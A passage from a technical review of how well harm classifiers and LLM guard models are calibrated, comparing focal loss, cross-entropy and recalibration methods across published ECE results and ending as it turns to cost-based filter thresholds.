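| ECE (percent) | 16.8 | 16.6 | 13.9 | 8.0 | 7.8 |

Gamma = 5 halved the ECE and hardly changed the accuracy, whereas gamma = 3 was already too high on SST with two classes. The results differ because of how overconfident the cross-entropy classifier was to begin with. It got 16.4 percent of the messages wrong and had an ECE of 16.8 percent. The two figures can be this close only if its confidence was nearly always close to 100 percent, whether it was right or wrong.

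In the ideal two-class case, gamma = 5 shrinks the logits by a factor of about 5.6. A classifier with ordinary overconfidence, which a temperature of 2 would correct, would become badly underconfident. The Amazon classifier was far more overconfident than that. Errors in the training labels may have contributed to this, because a network that memorises a wrong label becomes confident in the wrong answer.

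Wang and colleagues did not compare focal loss with temperature scaling. They cite the extra step after training as a drawback of temperature scaling, but they could have fitted a temperature on the hand-labelled messages they already used to choose a threshold.

They also report that average cross-entropy on the test messages fell from 2.16 to 0.18 as gamma rose to 10. The 0.18 is hard to reconcile with that classifier's error rate of 18.4 percent. With two labels, every wrong answer has a cross-entropy of at least log(2), or 0.69, so an average of 0.18 would require confidence barely above 50 percent on every wrong answer and typically about 94 percent on the right ones. The reported values may instead be the focal loss, which shrinks as gamma grows even if the scores stay the same.

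A second classifier chose among five reasons for a return. Its ECE was 3.7 percent with cross-entropy, 2.3 percent at gamma = 1 and about 3.7 percent again at gamma = 5. There was little overconfidence to remove, so a small gain at gamma = 1 is plausible. The result for gamma = 5 is doubtful, because its accuracy, precision, recall and F1 all match those of cross-entropy to three decimal places, which is unlikely for two separately trained networks. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are.)

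Amazon deployed the classifier with gamma = 1, the setting that barely changed the ECE of the two-class model. Wang and colleagues set its threshold at 0.512, aiming for a precision of 85 percent. They checked 485 live conversations in which the classifier had reported a defective item, and found that it was right in 384. They give the precision as 83.8 percent, but 384 out of 485 is 79.2 percent. Allowing for sampling error, the counts are consistent with a precision between about 76 and 83 percent, which is below the target. In an online trial, the chatbot resolved more conversations without human help when it had the classifier than when it did not. This is not evidence for focal loss over cross-entropy, because the trial did not compare the two losses.

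### Whether cross-entropy scores can take a threshold

Wang and colleagues also argue that cross-entropy pushes most scores so close to 0 or 1 that a developer cannot tune the threshold to reach a chosen precision or recall, whereas focal loss spreads the scores out and makes this possible. If they are right, this would matter a great deal for harm filters.

But the available trade-offs depend only on how the scores rank the messages, so if the two losses produce the same ranking, they offer the same trade-offs at different thresholds. The useful threshold might be 0.7 for the focal-loss scores and 0.9997 for the cross-entropy scores. A developer who finds such numbers awkward can set the threshold on the logit or divide all the logits by a constant. Dividing by 5 changes a score of 0.99 to 0.71 and a score of 0.9999 to 0.86, which spreads the scores out without retraining.

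The published figures do not show that focal loss ranks the messages better than cross-entropy does, which would be a real advantage. At the default threshold of 0.5, the cross-entropy classifier had the highest F1, 0.828, compared with 0.827 for focal loss at gamma = 5 and 0.817 at gamma = 1. Wang and colleagues plot precision against recall for each loss but give no AUROC or table of precision at equal recall.

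Their observation does point to two practical problems. A developer who tries thresholds in steps of 0.01 will find few useful ones if most scores are above 0.99 or below 0.01, and heavy rounding can give different examples the same score. Smaller steps and more decimal places solve both problems, so the claim that cross-entropy cannot reach a precision target is too strong.

### Baszta, a harm classifier with measured calibration

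In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) trained a harm classifier for Polish text with focal loss and measured its calibration. The classifier, also called Baszta, is a fine-tuned version of HerBERT, a Polish language model with 124 million parameters. It gives separate scores for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm, so each category is a two-class problem. They combined focal loss at gamma = 1.5 with R-Drop, which passes each text through the network twice, with different parts switched off at random, and penalises differences between the two results.

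The fitted temperatures agree with the theory. On a validation set with both harmful and harmless text, they were 0.65 for hate and crime, 0.55 for self-harm and 0.5 for vulgarity and sexual content. All are below 1, which means the raw scores were underconfident. The two-class formula gives 0.44 for an ideal classifier at gamma = 1.5. The fitted values are slightly higher, as one would expect if mild overfitting offset part of the shift.

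Two things weaken this evidence. About 5 percent of the distinct texts in the validation set also appear in the training data, and a classifier is usually more accurate on texts it has already seen, which can make its scores look underconfident. Górski and colleagues also report no temperatures for the same model trained with cross-entropy, so R-Drop could have caused some of the effect.

They measured ECE on a different set, Gadzi Język, which contains 520 Polish prompts written to draw harmful answers from a chatbot. For comparison, they ran Sójka, a Polish harm classifier of similar size trained with cross-entropy. The figures are averages over the five categories.

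| | ECE (percent) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Baszta, focal loss | 9.2 | 0.075 |
| Baszta after temperature scaling | 10.7 | 0.068 |
| Baszta with class weights | 13.3 | 0.093 |
| Baszta with a different pooling step | 10.9 | 0.093 |
| Sójka, cross-entropy | 13.6 | 0.114 |

Baszta's ECE was 4.4 points lower than Sójka's, but the loss may not be the only cause, because the two classifiers differ in other ways. Baszta started from a different language model and was trained on about 26,000 texts, nearly four times as many as Sójka. Some of its training prompts imitated the commanding style of Gadzi Język. Changing only how Baszta pools its internal representation of a text moved its ECE by 1.7 points.

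The test set is also unbalanced, which the averages don't show. Of the 520 prompts, 505 count as crime, while only 43 count as hate, 31 as self-harm, 18 as sexual content and 4 as vulgar. In the four rare categories, a classifier gets a small ECE by giving nearly every prompt a low score. An average ECE of 9.2 percent over five categories means a total of 46 percentage points, most of which could come from crime alone.

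The class-weight result is more informative because it comes from a controlled comparison. Górski and colleagues changed only the class weights, giving harmful examples an alpha between 0.82 and 0.94, with larger values for rarer categories. The ECE rose from 9.2 to 13.3 percent. If harmless examples received the usual weight of 1 minus alpha, this increase is expected, because the weights raise every score. In an ideal classifier with alpha = 0.94, a score of 0.5 would correspond to a 6 percent chance of harm. On the validation set, the weights raised the average F1 over the five categories from 0.911 to 0.914, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have kept them.

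### What went wrong on unfamiliar prompts

An earlier version of Baszta gave very low scores to many of the harmful prompts in Gadzi Język. Its average crime score for prompts about crime was 0.19, compared with 0.83 on the validation set. Górski and colleagues call this underconfidence and blame focal loss with a high gamma.

Focal loss is an unlikely cause. It moves scores towards 0.5, so it could lower a score of 0.83 to 0.7 or 0.6 but not to 0.19. A score of 0.19 means 81 percent confidence that the prompt is not about crime. Nearly all the prompts in the set are about crime, so the classifier was confidently wrong. Górski and colleagues later fitted a temperature of 4.3 for the final model's crime scores on this set, and a temperature that far above 1 indicates overconfidence.

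The change in the kind of text better explains the low scores. Most training texts were statements, whereas the prompts in Gadzi Język are commands, such as requests to devise a plan or describe a method. Adding 340 artificial crime prompts phrased as commands raised the average crime score from 0.19 to nearly 0.55. Górski and colleagues prefer a low gamma because they believe it produces better scores on unfamiliar text, but they report no test that changes only gamma and measures calibration.

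When they tried to repair the scores, the results depended heavily on the data used for recalibration. They first fitted a temperature and a threshold for each category on part of Gadzi Język, which contains no harmless text. For crime, this gave a temperature of 4.3 and a threshold of 0.025. A typical safe text has a crime logit of about −3.3, which becomes a score of about 0.3 after scaling, so the filter flagged every safe text as crime. When they refitted the settings on data that included safe text, the filter flagged only 5.5 percent of safe texts, but the average F1 on Gadzi Język fell from 0.70 to 0.50.

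Górski and colleagues also found that adding temperature scaling to fitted thresholds raised the average F1 on held-out prompts from 0.603 to 0.699. Scaling leaves the ranking within each category unchanged, so the gain must come from how the search chose its thresholds, perhaps because it moved in coarse steps or because a threshold's position between two prompts was a matter of chance. Chance is a serious possibility because the vulgar category has only four positive examples in the whole set and counts for a fifth of the average. Spreading out the scores can make a threshold search work better even when the classifier has not improved, which is the practical problem behind the claim by Wang and colleagues.

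### Does focal loss catch more harmful text?

Most developers who use focal loss in harm classifiers do so because they hope to catch more of the rare harmful examples. Górski and colleagues tested this by replacing both focal loss and R-Drop with cross-entropy, which lowered the average F1 on Gadzi Język from 0.633 to 0.505. They conclude that the combination of focal loss and R-Drop is essential for their data.

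The four vulgar prompts account for more than half of this drop. F1 for that category fell from 0.400 to zero, which accounts for 0.08 of the 0.128 drop in the five-category average. Removing R-Drop alone lowered the average by 0.02, so focal loss may explain much of the rest, but there is too little evidence to establish how much. Cross-entropy can work on this task. Sójka, which uses it, reached an average F1 of 0.782 on part of the same set after Górski and colleagues tuned its thresholds. Baszta reached 0.712 under matching conditions, although the difference was not statistically significant.

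Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. They collected 41,944 pairs of a prompt and a chatbot's response, of which 3.7 percent were harmful, and fine-tuned five classifiers to detect the harmful pairs. For each classifier they tried six ways of handling the imbalance: plain cross-entropy, a weighted loss, oversampling, undersampling, weighted oversampling and focal loss. They kept the method with the highest recall on validation data and used F1 to decide between methods whose recall was within 0.02. The table shows the method chosen for each classifier and its results on the test pairs. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and a random ranking would score about 0.04 here.

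| Classifier | Method chosen | AUPRC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Weighted loss | 0.885 | 0.807 |
| LAYA | Focal loss | 0.706 | 0.654 |
| WildGuard | Oversampling | 0.685 | 0.655 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | Plain cross-entropy | 0.683 | 0.695 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | Oversampling | 0.646 | 0.675 |

Focal loss performed best only for LAYA, which combines a text encoder with a small decision layer. No method performed best for more than two of the five classifiers, so the results do not support a general preference for focal loss. The results also do not show that LAYA gained much from it, because Mishra and colleagues give no results for the methods that performed worse. They do not state the gamma they used or report any calibration measure.

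It is also uncertain which methods were best. At a harmful rate of 3.7 percent, the 5,236 validation pairs include about 190 harmful ones, so a difference of 0.02 in recall amounts to about four pairs. Choosing by recall can also favour methods that raise all the scores. Mishra and colleagues oversampled the harmful pairs to 20 percent of the training data, which has this effect. If they measured recall at a fixed threshold, oversampling could have won without ranking the pairs better. However, they chose a separate threshold for each final classifier by maximising F1 on the validation pairs, which makes the test results less sensitive to such shifts.

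Focal loss has also done well in detecting toxic comments. Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023), in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, compared many kinds of model on comments from news sites. RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT, had the best AUROC and the best results on measures of bias when trained with focal loss. However, all the BERT-type models performed about equally well, which suggests that its lead was small. These results also don't show whether focal loss improved calibration.

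Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) report similar evidence from a related task in *Ustnlp16 at SemEval-2025 Task 9*. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to identify food hazards in short texts, some of them from very rare categories. Training on altered copies of the texts significantly improved accuracy and F1. Adding focal loss and oversampling made the models more robust, particularly on examples that were hard to classify. Because they combined these methods, the gain cannot be attributed to focal loss alone. Accuracy and F1 also do not measure whether the scores match frequencies.

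### What carries over to guard models

A higher gamma should also bring guard models' scores closer to 0.5, since the theory for two labels, the falling temperatures on SST and the temperatures below 1 for Baszta all indicate this effect. The size of the shift is less predictable, since the effect on SST was smaller than the formula predicts at gammas of 1 and 2.

Better calibration is much less certain to carry over. Focal loss helped most where cross-entropy had produced extreme overconfidence, in the 20 Newsgroups network and the Amazon classifier, neither of which was a pretrained language model. Training time may also matter. Mukhoti and colleagues trained their SST network for 25 passes over 6,920 reviews and their newsgroup network for 50 passes over about 15,000 posts, which leaves plenty of opportunity for overfitting.

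By contrast, a toxicity classifier with a pretrained base and a short training run showed almost no overall overconfidence. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with plain cross-entropy for two passes over 160,000 comments from Civil Comments. The ECE was 1.3 percent and the best temperature was 1.0, so focal loss would have had almost no overall overconfidence to remove. If focal loss shifted this classifier's scores as the theory predicts, a comment with a 90 percent chance of being toxic would score only about 0.69 at gamma = 2.

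The low overall ECE hid overconfidence on some kinds of comment. The ECE was 1.0 percent for the 91 percent of test comments that mentioned no identity group, but 8.7 percent for comments that mentioned white people and 14.4 percent for those that mentioned Jewish people. The last figure comes from only 83 comments. Lowering confidence everywhere, whether with a single temperature or a single gamma, might improve the scores for comments that mention these groups but worsen them for most other comments.

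Surana also tested two ways of reweighting the training data. One gave more weight to rarer combinations of identity group and label, which raised the ECE to 4.2 percent. The other, Group DRO, kept increasing the weight of whichever group had the highest loss, and the ECE rose to 13.4 percent. The best temperature was 1.0 in both cases, so temperature scaling gave no improvement. Neither method is focal loss, but Group DRO also puts more weight on data where the classifier does poorly. Its poor calibration is a reason to test calibration directly instead of assuming that temperature scaling will fix it later.

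Current guard models also differ from these classifiers in size and training. Baszta has 124 million parameters, while the version of Llama Guard 3 that Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned has 8 billion. They used QLoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Larger models can memorise more, but training only a few weights may limit this, so the overconfidence usually seen in smaller classifiers is a poor basis for choosing a guard model's gamma.

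The evidence on ranking is no stronger. Mishra and colleagues included focal loss among the options for Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, two guard models that generate their verdicts as text, and chose another method for both. Duchêne and colleagues got their best AUROC with focal loss, but from a smaller model that scores comments directly. A developer who tries focal loss on a guard model should compare it with cross-entropy at equal recall as well as on ECE, because at a fixed threshold a shift in the scores can look like a change in how well the model detects harm.

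## Measured calibration of guard models

Most guard models are overconfident, but how much varies widely between datasets. In the first broad test, the lowest average ECE was 14.4 percent on prompts and 11.4 percent on chatbot responses. Some later guards do better, and one becomes well calibrated with just a single temperature. This variation matters for focal loss, which lowers confidence on all inputs, including those where the guard is not overconfident.

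### Nine guards on twelve datasets

Liu and colleagues ran nine open guard models on 12 public datasets. Six can classify user prompts, and all nine can classify chatbot responses. The guards use different harm categories, so the comparison used only the safe-or-unsafe label. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, had the lowest average ECE on prompts, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses.

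The ECE varies widely around these averages. The table gives the ECE on each set of prompts, in percent, for WildGuard and Meta's Llama Guard 3.

| Dataset | Share of prompts that are harmful | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 13 | 14.5 | 19.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31 | 13.9 | 33.8 |
| WildGuardMix | 44 | 20.5 | 19.7 |
| XSTest | 44 | 13.9 | 5.0 |
| Aegis | 65 | 33.4 | 12.0 |
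| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| HarmBench | 100 | 8.8 | 6.3 |

On WildGuardMix, both guards gave most of their verdicts a confidence between 90 and 100 percent. Six of the nine guards tended towards overconfidence. The exceptions were MD-Judge and the two versions of Aegis-Guard, which Nvidia adapted from the first Llama Guard.

Calibration was worst on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get it past a chatbot's safeguards. On 602 jailbreaks, ECE ranged from 34.9 to 69.3 percent when the guards classified the prompts, and from 12.1 to 30.8 percent when they classified the responses. Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreak prompts differ more from ordinary text than the responses do. WildGuard had the best F1 on the prompts, 92.8 percent, but its ECE was 34.9 percent.

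Overconfidence alone cannot explain WildGuard's ECE of 34.9 percent alongside its F1 of 92.8 percent. An F1 that high means that at most 13.4 percent of the verdicts were wrong, whatever the mix of labels. Because confidence cannot exceed 100 percent, overconfidence can add no more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. If both figures describe the same verdicts, at least 21 of the 34.9 points must come from groups of predictions in which WildGuard was underconfident.

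The same thing happened on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 harmful prompts. Llama Guard 2 missed 8 percent of them, but its ECE was 26.5 percent. It must have classified many of these prompts as harmful with scores well below 1. Lowering its confidence further would make those scores worse.

### What recalibration repaired

Liu and colleagues then tried to recalibrate the scores without retraining the guards. For temperature scaling, they fitted one temperature per guard on XSTest, which has 450 prompts, and used it on every other dataset. This helped very little on prompts, where the largest fall in average ECE was from 28.5 to 26.3 percent, for the first Llama Guard. On responses, average ECE fell for eight of the nine guards, by up to 3.3 points. It rose from 11.4 to 14.5 percent for MD-Judge, which had not been overconfident before scaling.

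Temperature scaling worked better when the temperature was fitted on data more similar to the test data. Fitting it on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training set lowered Llama Guard 3's ECE on WildGuardMix from 20.5 to 16.4 percent for prompts and from 11.1 to 8.6 percent for responses. The temperature fitted on XSTest had left the prompt ECE at 20.4 percent and raised the response ECE to 13.0 percent.

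The remaining 16.4 percent is still high, perhaps because the guard's "unsafe" verdicts are more reliable than its "safe" ones. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.4 percent of the harmless prompts in WildGuardMix and missed 34.9 percent of the harmful ones, so its "unsafe" verdicts were right about 92 percent of the time and its "safe" verdicts about 78 percent. Temperature scaling adjusts equal confidence in "safe" and "unsafe" by the same amount, so it cannot correct this difference.

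Contextual calibration can change the balance between "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts without labelled data. The operator gives the guard an input without content, such as a single space, and records the probability of each verdict. Any difference between the two probabilities must come from the guard's instructions or training, because the input contains nothing to judge. For each real input, the operator then divides each verdict's probability by its recorded value and rescales the results to add up to 1.

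Contextual calibration divides a model's probabilities by those it gives for a blank prompt. For Llama Guard 3, these are 90.5 percent for "safe" and 9.5 percent for "unsafe", so calibration multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 90.5 / 9.5, or about 9.5. A score of 0.1 becomes 0.51, and a score of 0.3 becomes 0.80. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter then blocks every prompt whose original score was above 0.095. This has much the same effect as oversampling harmful examples, which also adds a constant to every logit.

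The method lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of the six guards, by between 0.2 and 2.9 points. On jailbreak prompts the changes were larger:

| Guard | Probability of "safe" for a blank prompt | Odds of "unsafe" multiplied by | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 99.5 | 199 | 34.9 | 26.2 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9 | 90 | 59.6 | 35.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5 | 9.5 | 46.2 | 36.3 |
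| Llama Guard | 75.5 | 3.1 | 69.3 | 58.7 |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 53.1 | 1.1 | 54.4 | 52.5 |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 29.4 | 0.4 | 40.4 | 54.5 |

ECE fell for every guard whose scores went up and rose for the one guard whose scores went down. This would be expected on a set of disguised harmful requests, where a higher score is nearly always more accurate, so it does not show that the method found the right correction.

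Multiplying WildGuard's odds of harm by 199 reduced its ECE to 0.2 percent on SimpleSafetyTests and 0.1 percent on HarmBench, where every prompt is harmful. But it raised the ECE from 33.8 to 58.7 percent on the OpenAI Moderation set, where 31 percent of prompts are harmful. The method also raised MD-Judge's average ECE on responses from 11.4 to 33.3 percent.

Liu and colleagues tested a third method, batch calibration, which estimates the guard's bias from its average output on a batch of unlabelled inputs. If the whole batch is harmful, a high average is correct, but the method removes it as bias. On HarmBench, batch calibration raised WildGuard's ECE from 6.3 to 30.6 percent.

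### Guards compared with general models

Guard models are usually better calibrated than general language models doing the same job. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four guards and six general models on the same items, about 200 from each of six public datasets, half harmful and half harmless. The table gives averages in percent. Because the two labels are equally common, the mean of the two error rates is close to the overall error rate.

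| | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Mean error rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General models | 32.9 | 18.2 | 25.6 | 20.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8 | 34.5 | 19.7 | 15.5 |
| WildGuard | 13.1 | 10.9 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8 | 50.2 | 27.0 | 17.8 |
| Aegis-Guard | 18.7 | 16.7 | 17.7 | 7.6 |

A classifier that was always 100 percent confident would have an ECE equal to its error rate. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard have ECEs a little under 80 percent of their error rates, about the same proportion as the general models, so their calibration is better mainly because they make fewer mistakes. Aegis-Guard makes more mistakes than WildGuard but has a lower ECE, so it must be less confident when it is wrong.

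Google's ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items. Its policy covers only four types of harm, and it missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 categories. WildGuard and Aegis-Guard had an advantage because their training data overlapped with the datasets that share their names. When those datasets were excluded, the guards' average ECE was 13 percent, still well below that of the general models.

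Hu fitted temperatures only for the general models. They ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Temperatures that high indicate substantial overconfidence that focal loss could reduce, since the two-class formula offsets a temperature of about 2.75 at gamma = 2. But they are a poor basis for choosing gamma for a guard, because the general models were not trained for moderation and some were strongly biased towards one answer. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, flagged 85 percent of the harmless items.

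### Guards with better-calibrated scores

Lek and colleagues measured the calibration of 13 guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard, on seven datasets. LLaDA-Guard compares how well a text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe". The table shows eight of the guards. Cross-entropy here is the average over test examples, and it penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the other two measures do.

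| Guard | ECE (percent) | Brier score | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9 | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6 | 0.104 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8 | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 16.6 | 0.136 | 0.52 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8 | 0.207 | 0.63 |

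LLaDA-Guard had the best average on all three measures, but its average ECE was less than one percentage point below Llama Guard 3's, and it had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven datasets. It was more consistent than the other models, with no ECE above 16 percent. Averaging its score over several passes, each hiding different words of the text, improved its calibration on validation data.

NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 have almost the same ECE, but Llama Guard 4's cross-entropy is more than three times as high. If Llama Guard 4 was wrong on about 13 percent of examples, and those errors account for nearly all of its loss, then it typically gave the correct label a probability of around two in a million when it was wrong. Its ECE would be almost the same if its confidence in those wrong labels were 99 percent instead of 99.9998 percent.

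Lek and colleagues therefore also measured the share of all test examples that each guard got wrong with more than 90 percent confidence. They plot this share but don't tabulate it. LLaDA-Guard was among the guards with both a low ECE and few such errors, while Qwen3Guard, which ranked inputs better, was substantially worse on both. For a filter, this measure is more useful than ECE alone because an operator who sends only low-confidence inputs to reviewers will never see these errors.

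ResponseGuard, which Na designed to check a chatbot's answer while it is being written, has the best published overall calibration of any guard. Its ECE was 4.3 percent, and fitting a single temperature reduced it to 1.5 percent. Setting aside the half of the cases in which the guard was least confident lowered its error rate from 17.2 percent to 5.5 percent on the rest, so its confidence also separated right verdicts from wrong ones.

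Na compared ResponseGuard with a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In that guard, 99.8 percent of the scores were at 0 or 1, probably because its written reasoning usually points to only one answer by the time it reaches a verdict. Na gives no ECE for the reasoning guard, but with scores like these it must be close to the guard's error rate. Such scores are also of little use to an operator who needs a strict threshold.

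### The same guard with different figures

Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, has some of the most varied results. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) reports October 2026 tests of its smallest version and several models built to return a decision score instead of text, including Jev. Messoudi and Mansar also trained a simple logistic regression on about 2,000 examples from each dataset, using a language model's numerical summaries of the text as inputs. The table gives ECE in percent, with AUROC in brackets.

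| | WildGuardMix | Aegis | S-Labs (prompt injection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.5 (0.950) | 27.7 (0.929) | 47.4 (0.968) |
| Jev | 3.4 (0.963) | 18.3 (0.936) | 18.5 (0.947) |
| Logistic regression | 4.2 (0.946) | 3.7 (0.934) | 8.7 (0.996) |

On Aegis, all three models rank prompts about equally well, but Qwen3Guard's ECE is more than seven times that of the logistic regression. The logistic regression was trained on examples with Aegis labels, so its scores matched how often prompts in that dataset are labeled harmful.

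The S-Labs result is more extreme. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in a text to take control of an AI system, and they need not mention anything harmful. At a threshold of 0.15, Qwen3Guard passed all the harmless prompts and, by the published rates, about 92 percent of the injections. It gave nearly everything a very low score, but the injections usually scored higher than the harmless prompts, so a much lower threshold could separate them fairly well.

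Differences in labelling policy explain part of the variation between datasets. Hu asked two language models to relabel 25 items from each of six datasets according to the dataset's own policy, and measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The models' agreement with the published labels was at least 0.84 on five datasets but only 0.68 and 0.61 on Aegis, where their agreement with each other was 0.91. The sample is small, but it suggests that the Aegis labels follow a standard that a model would not infer from the written policy. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard both had high ECEs on Aegis.

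A guard's measured calibration also depends on the share of harmful prompts in the dataset. Llama Guard 3 missed half of the harmful prompts in ToxicChat and flagged 5 percent of the harmless ones. Because only 13 percent of the prompts in ToxicChat are harmful, it was wrong on 11 percent of all prompts. With the same two error rates on a dataset where 65 percent of prompts are harmful, as in Aegis, it would be wrong on 34 percent. If it was nearly always confident in its answers, its ECE would also triple.

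How researchers turn token logits into scores can also change the result. Liu and colleagues used only the logits of the two verdict tokens. On the two moderation datasets, Messoudi and Mansar instead computed probabilities over the whole vocabulary and added up those for all variants of "Unsafe". Qwen3Guard can also answer "Controversial", which its strict mode counts as unsafe. Lek and colleagues tested it in strict mode. The October score leaves out "Controversial", so it will be lower for borderline prompts.

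Llama Guard 3 allows a cleaner comparison because two groups tested it on the same public datasets. The F1 values for Liu and colleagues are calculated from their published error rates.

| Llama Guard 3 on | F1, Liu and colleagues | F1, Lek and colleagues | ECE, Liu and colleagues | ECE, Lek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 88.4 | 88.4 | 13.9 | 7.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 78.9 | 79.1 | 13.9 | 7.1 |
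| ToxicChat | 54.2 | 54.0 | 14.5 | 7.7 |

The F1 values are almost identical, so the guard must have given nearly the same verdicts in both tests. Yet one group's ECE is about twice the other's. Because the guard, prompts and labels were the same, the likely causes are differences in how the groups converted logits into scores and calculated ECE. An improvement in ECE of six or seven points from one paper to another may therefore have nothing to do with the guard.

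The type of bin probably matters less. Hu calculated ECE for the general models with bins of equal width and with bins holding equal numbers of items, and the results differed by at most 0.3 points. Pooling the datasets had a larger effect. OLMo 2 7B had an ECE of 12.7 percent when Hu pooled all the items, but 17.2 percent when the ECEs of the separate datasets were averaged. Overconfidence on one dataset can cancel underconfidence on another in a pooled figure. The separate figures also have more random error, which tends to raise ECE.

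### How the guards were trained

There is no sign that any of the guards in these comparisons was trained with focal loss. LLaDA-Guard's loss is binary cross-entropy on the score, plus a term that rewards the model for reconstructing the text under the correct label. Na describes ResponseGuard's loss only as a binary objective, which is probably cross-entropy. Lek and colleagues say that Llama Guard, WildGuard, ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian, NemoGuard and Qwen3Guard were trained to predict a verdict token. The standard loss for that is cross-entropy on each token.

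If ResponseGuard and the older guards were all trained with cross-entropy, the choice of loss cannot explain why ResponseGuard's ECE is 4.3 percent and the older guards' figures are much higher. It is also unclear whether the reconstruction term improved LLaDA-Guard's calibration. Lek and colleagues tested the same trained model with an ordinary verdict token and found worse F1 and ranking, but they report no calibration figures for that version.

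### Errors that neither a temperature nor a loss removes

ResponseGuard's overconfidence comes closest to the kind that a single temperature setting can correct. On text, its average confidence was 89.5 percent and its accuracy was 84.7 percent. On images, its average confidence was 83.5 percent and its accuracy was 79.9 percent. One temperature worked so well because the model was overconfident by a similar amount on both, four or five points.

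Focal loss with gamma = 2, a common setting, would overcorrect this guard. It would lower a confidence of 89.5 percent to 69 percent, according to the two-class formula. The guard would be underconfident by about 16 points on text unless the operator fitted a temperature to undo the change.

Most of the other errors vary with the input. Suppose a guard gives every verdict a confidence of 95 percent, but is right on 95 percent of ordinary prompts and only 50 percent of jailbreaks. If the test set contains equal numbers of both, overall accuracy is 72.5 percent. A temperature of about 3 lowers every confidence to 72.5 percent, which brings the pooled ECE to zero. But the guard is now 22.5 points underconfident on ordinary prompts and 22.5 points overconfident on jailbreaks. In the ideal case, focal loss with a gamma of about 2.3 would have the same effect.

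A correction that improves a guard model's calibration on one dataset can worsen it on another. Contextual calibration raised all of Llama Guard 3's scores by the same amount on the logit scale. This reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 33.4 to 26.3 percent on Aegis and from 20.5 to 15.0 percent on WildGuardMix, but increased it from 13.9 to 28.3 percent on the OpenAI Moderation set. An operator whose traffic resembles a mixture of these datasets therefore cannot correct all of it by adding one constant to the logits.

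Calibration also varies with the chatbot that wrote the response. When Liu and colleagues grouped responses to jailbreaks by chatbot, one HarmBench classifier had an ECE of 3.0 percent on responses from Qwen and 30.1 percent on those from Solar. These groups contain only 62 and 45 responses, so some of the difference is chance. Most guards had an ECE of zero on responses from GPT-4 and Claude 2, because those models clearly refused the requests and the refusals were easy to classify.

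Some guards also classify the prompt when they are supposed to classify the response. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. The unsafe prompt raised the share of responses labeled unsafe by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard, 6 for LLaDA-Guard, and almost zero for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for prompts and responses. Temperature scaling would make the wrong verdicts less confident, but it would also lower the confidence of correct verdicts with the same score.

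Correcting these errors requires changing what the guard learns or receives as input, such as by adding training examples of the missing harm categories or using separate instructions for responses. An operator can find the errors by calculating calibration error for each source of traffic, type of attack and harm category, if each group has enough labelled examples. If the temperatures fitted to the groups are similar, one temperature will work for all of them. If some are far above 1 and others below it, no single temperature or gamma will suit all the traffic.

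## When a shifted score changes a filter's decisions

A shift in scores changes a filter's decisions only for inputs whose scores cross the threshold. The same shift from focal loss can leave every decision unchanged at one threshold and make the filter block several times as many harmless prompts at another. The outcome depends mainly on how the operator chose the threshold.

### The threshold that costs imply

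Suppose that blocking a harmless prompt costs c_false, passing a harmful one costs c_miss, and correct decisions cost nothing. Among prompts with a true probability of eta, blocking costs (1 − eta) × c_false per prompt on average, and passing costs eta × c_miss. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

eta > c_false / (c_false + c_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. Of ten prompts with that probability of being harmful, on average nine are harmless and one is harmful, so blocking them all causes nine false alarms and passing them all causes one miss, which is equally bad. Suspending an account is harsher than blocking a prompt, and an operator who thinks a wrongful suspension is nine times as bad as a missed one should suspend only above 0.9.

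The rule applies to the true probability. An operator who applies it to a score assumes that the score is calibrated.

### What miscalibration costs

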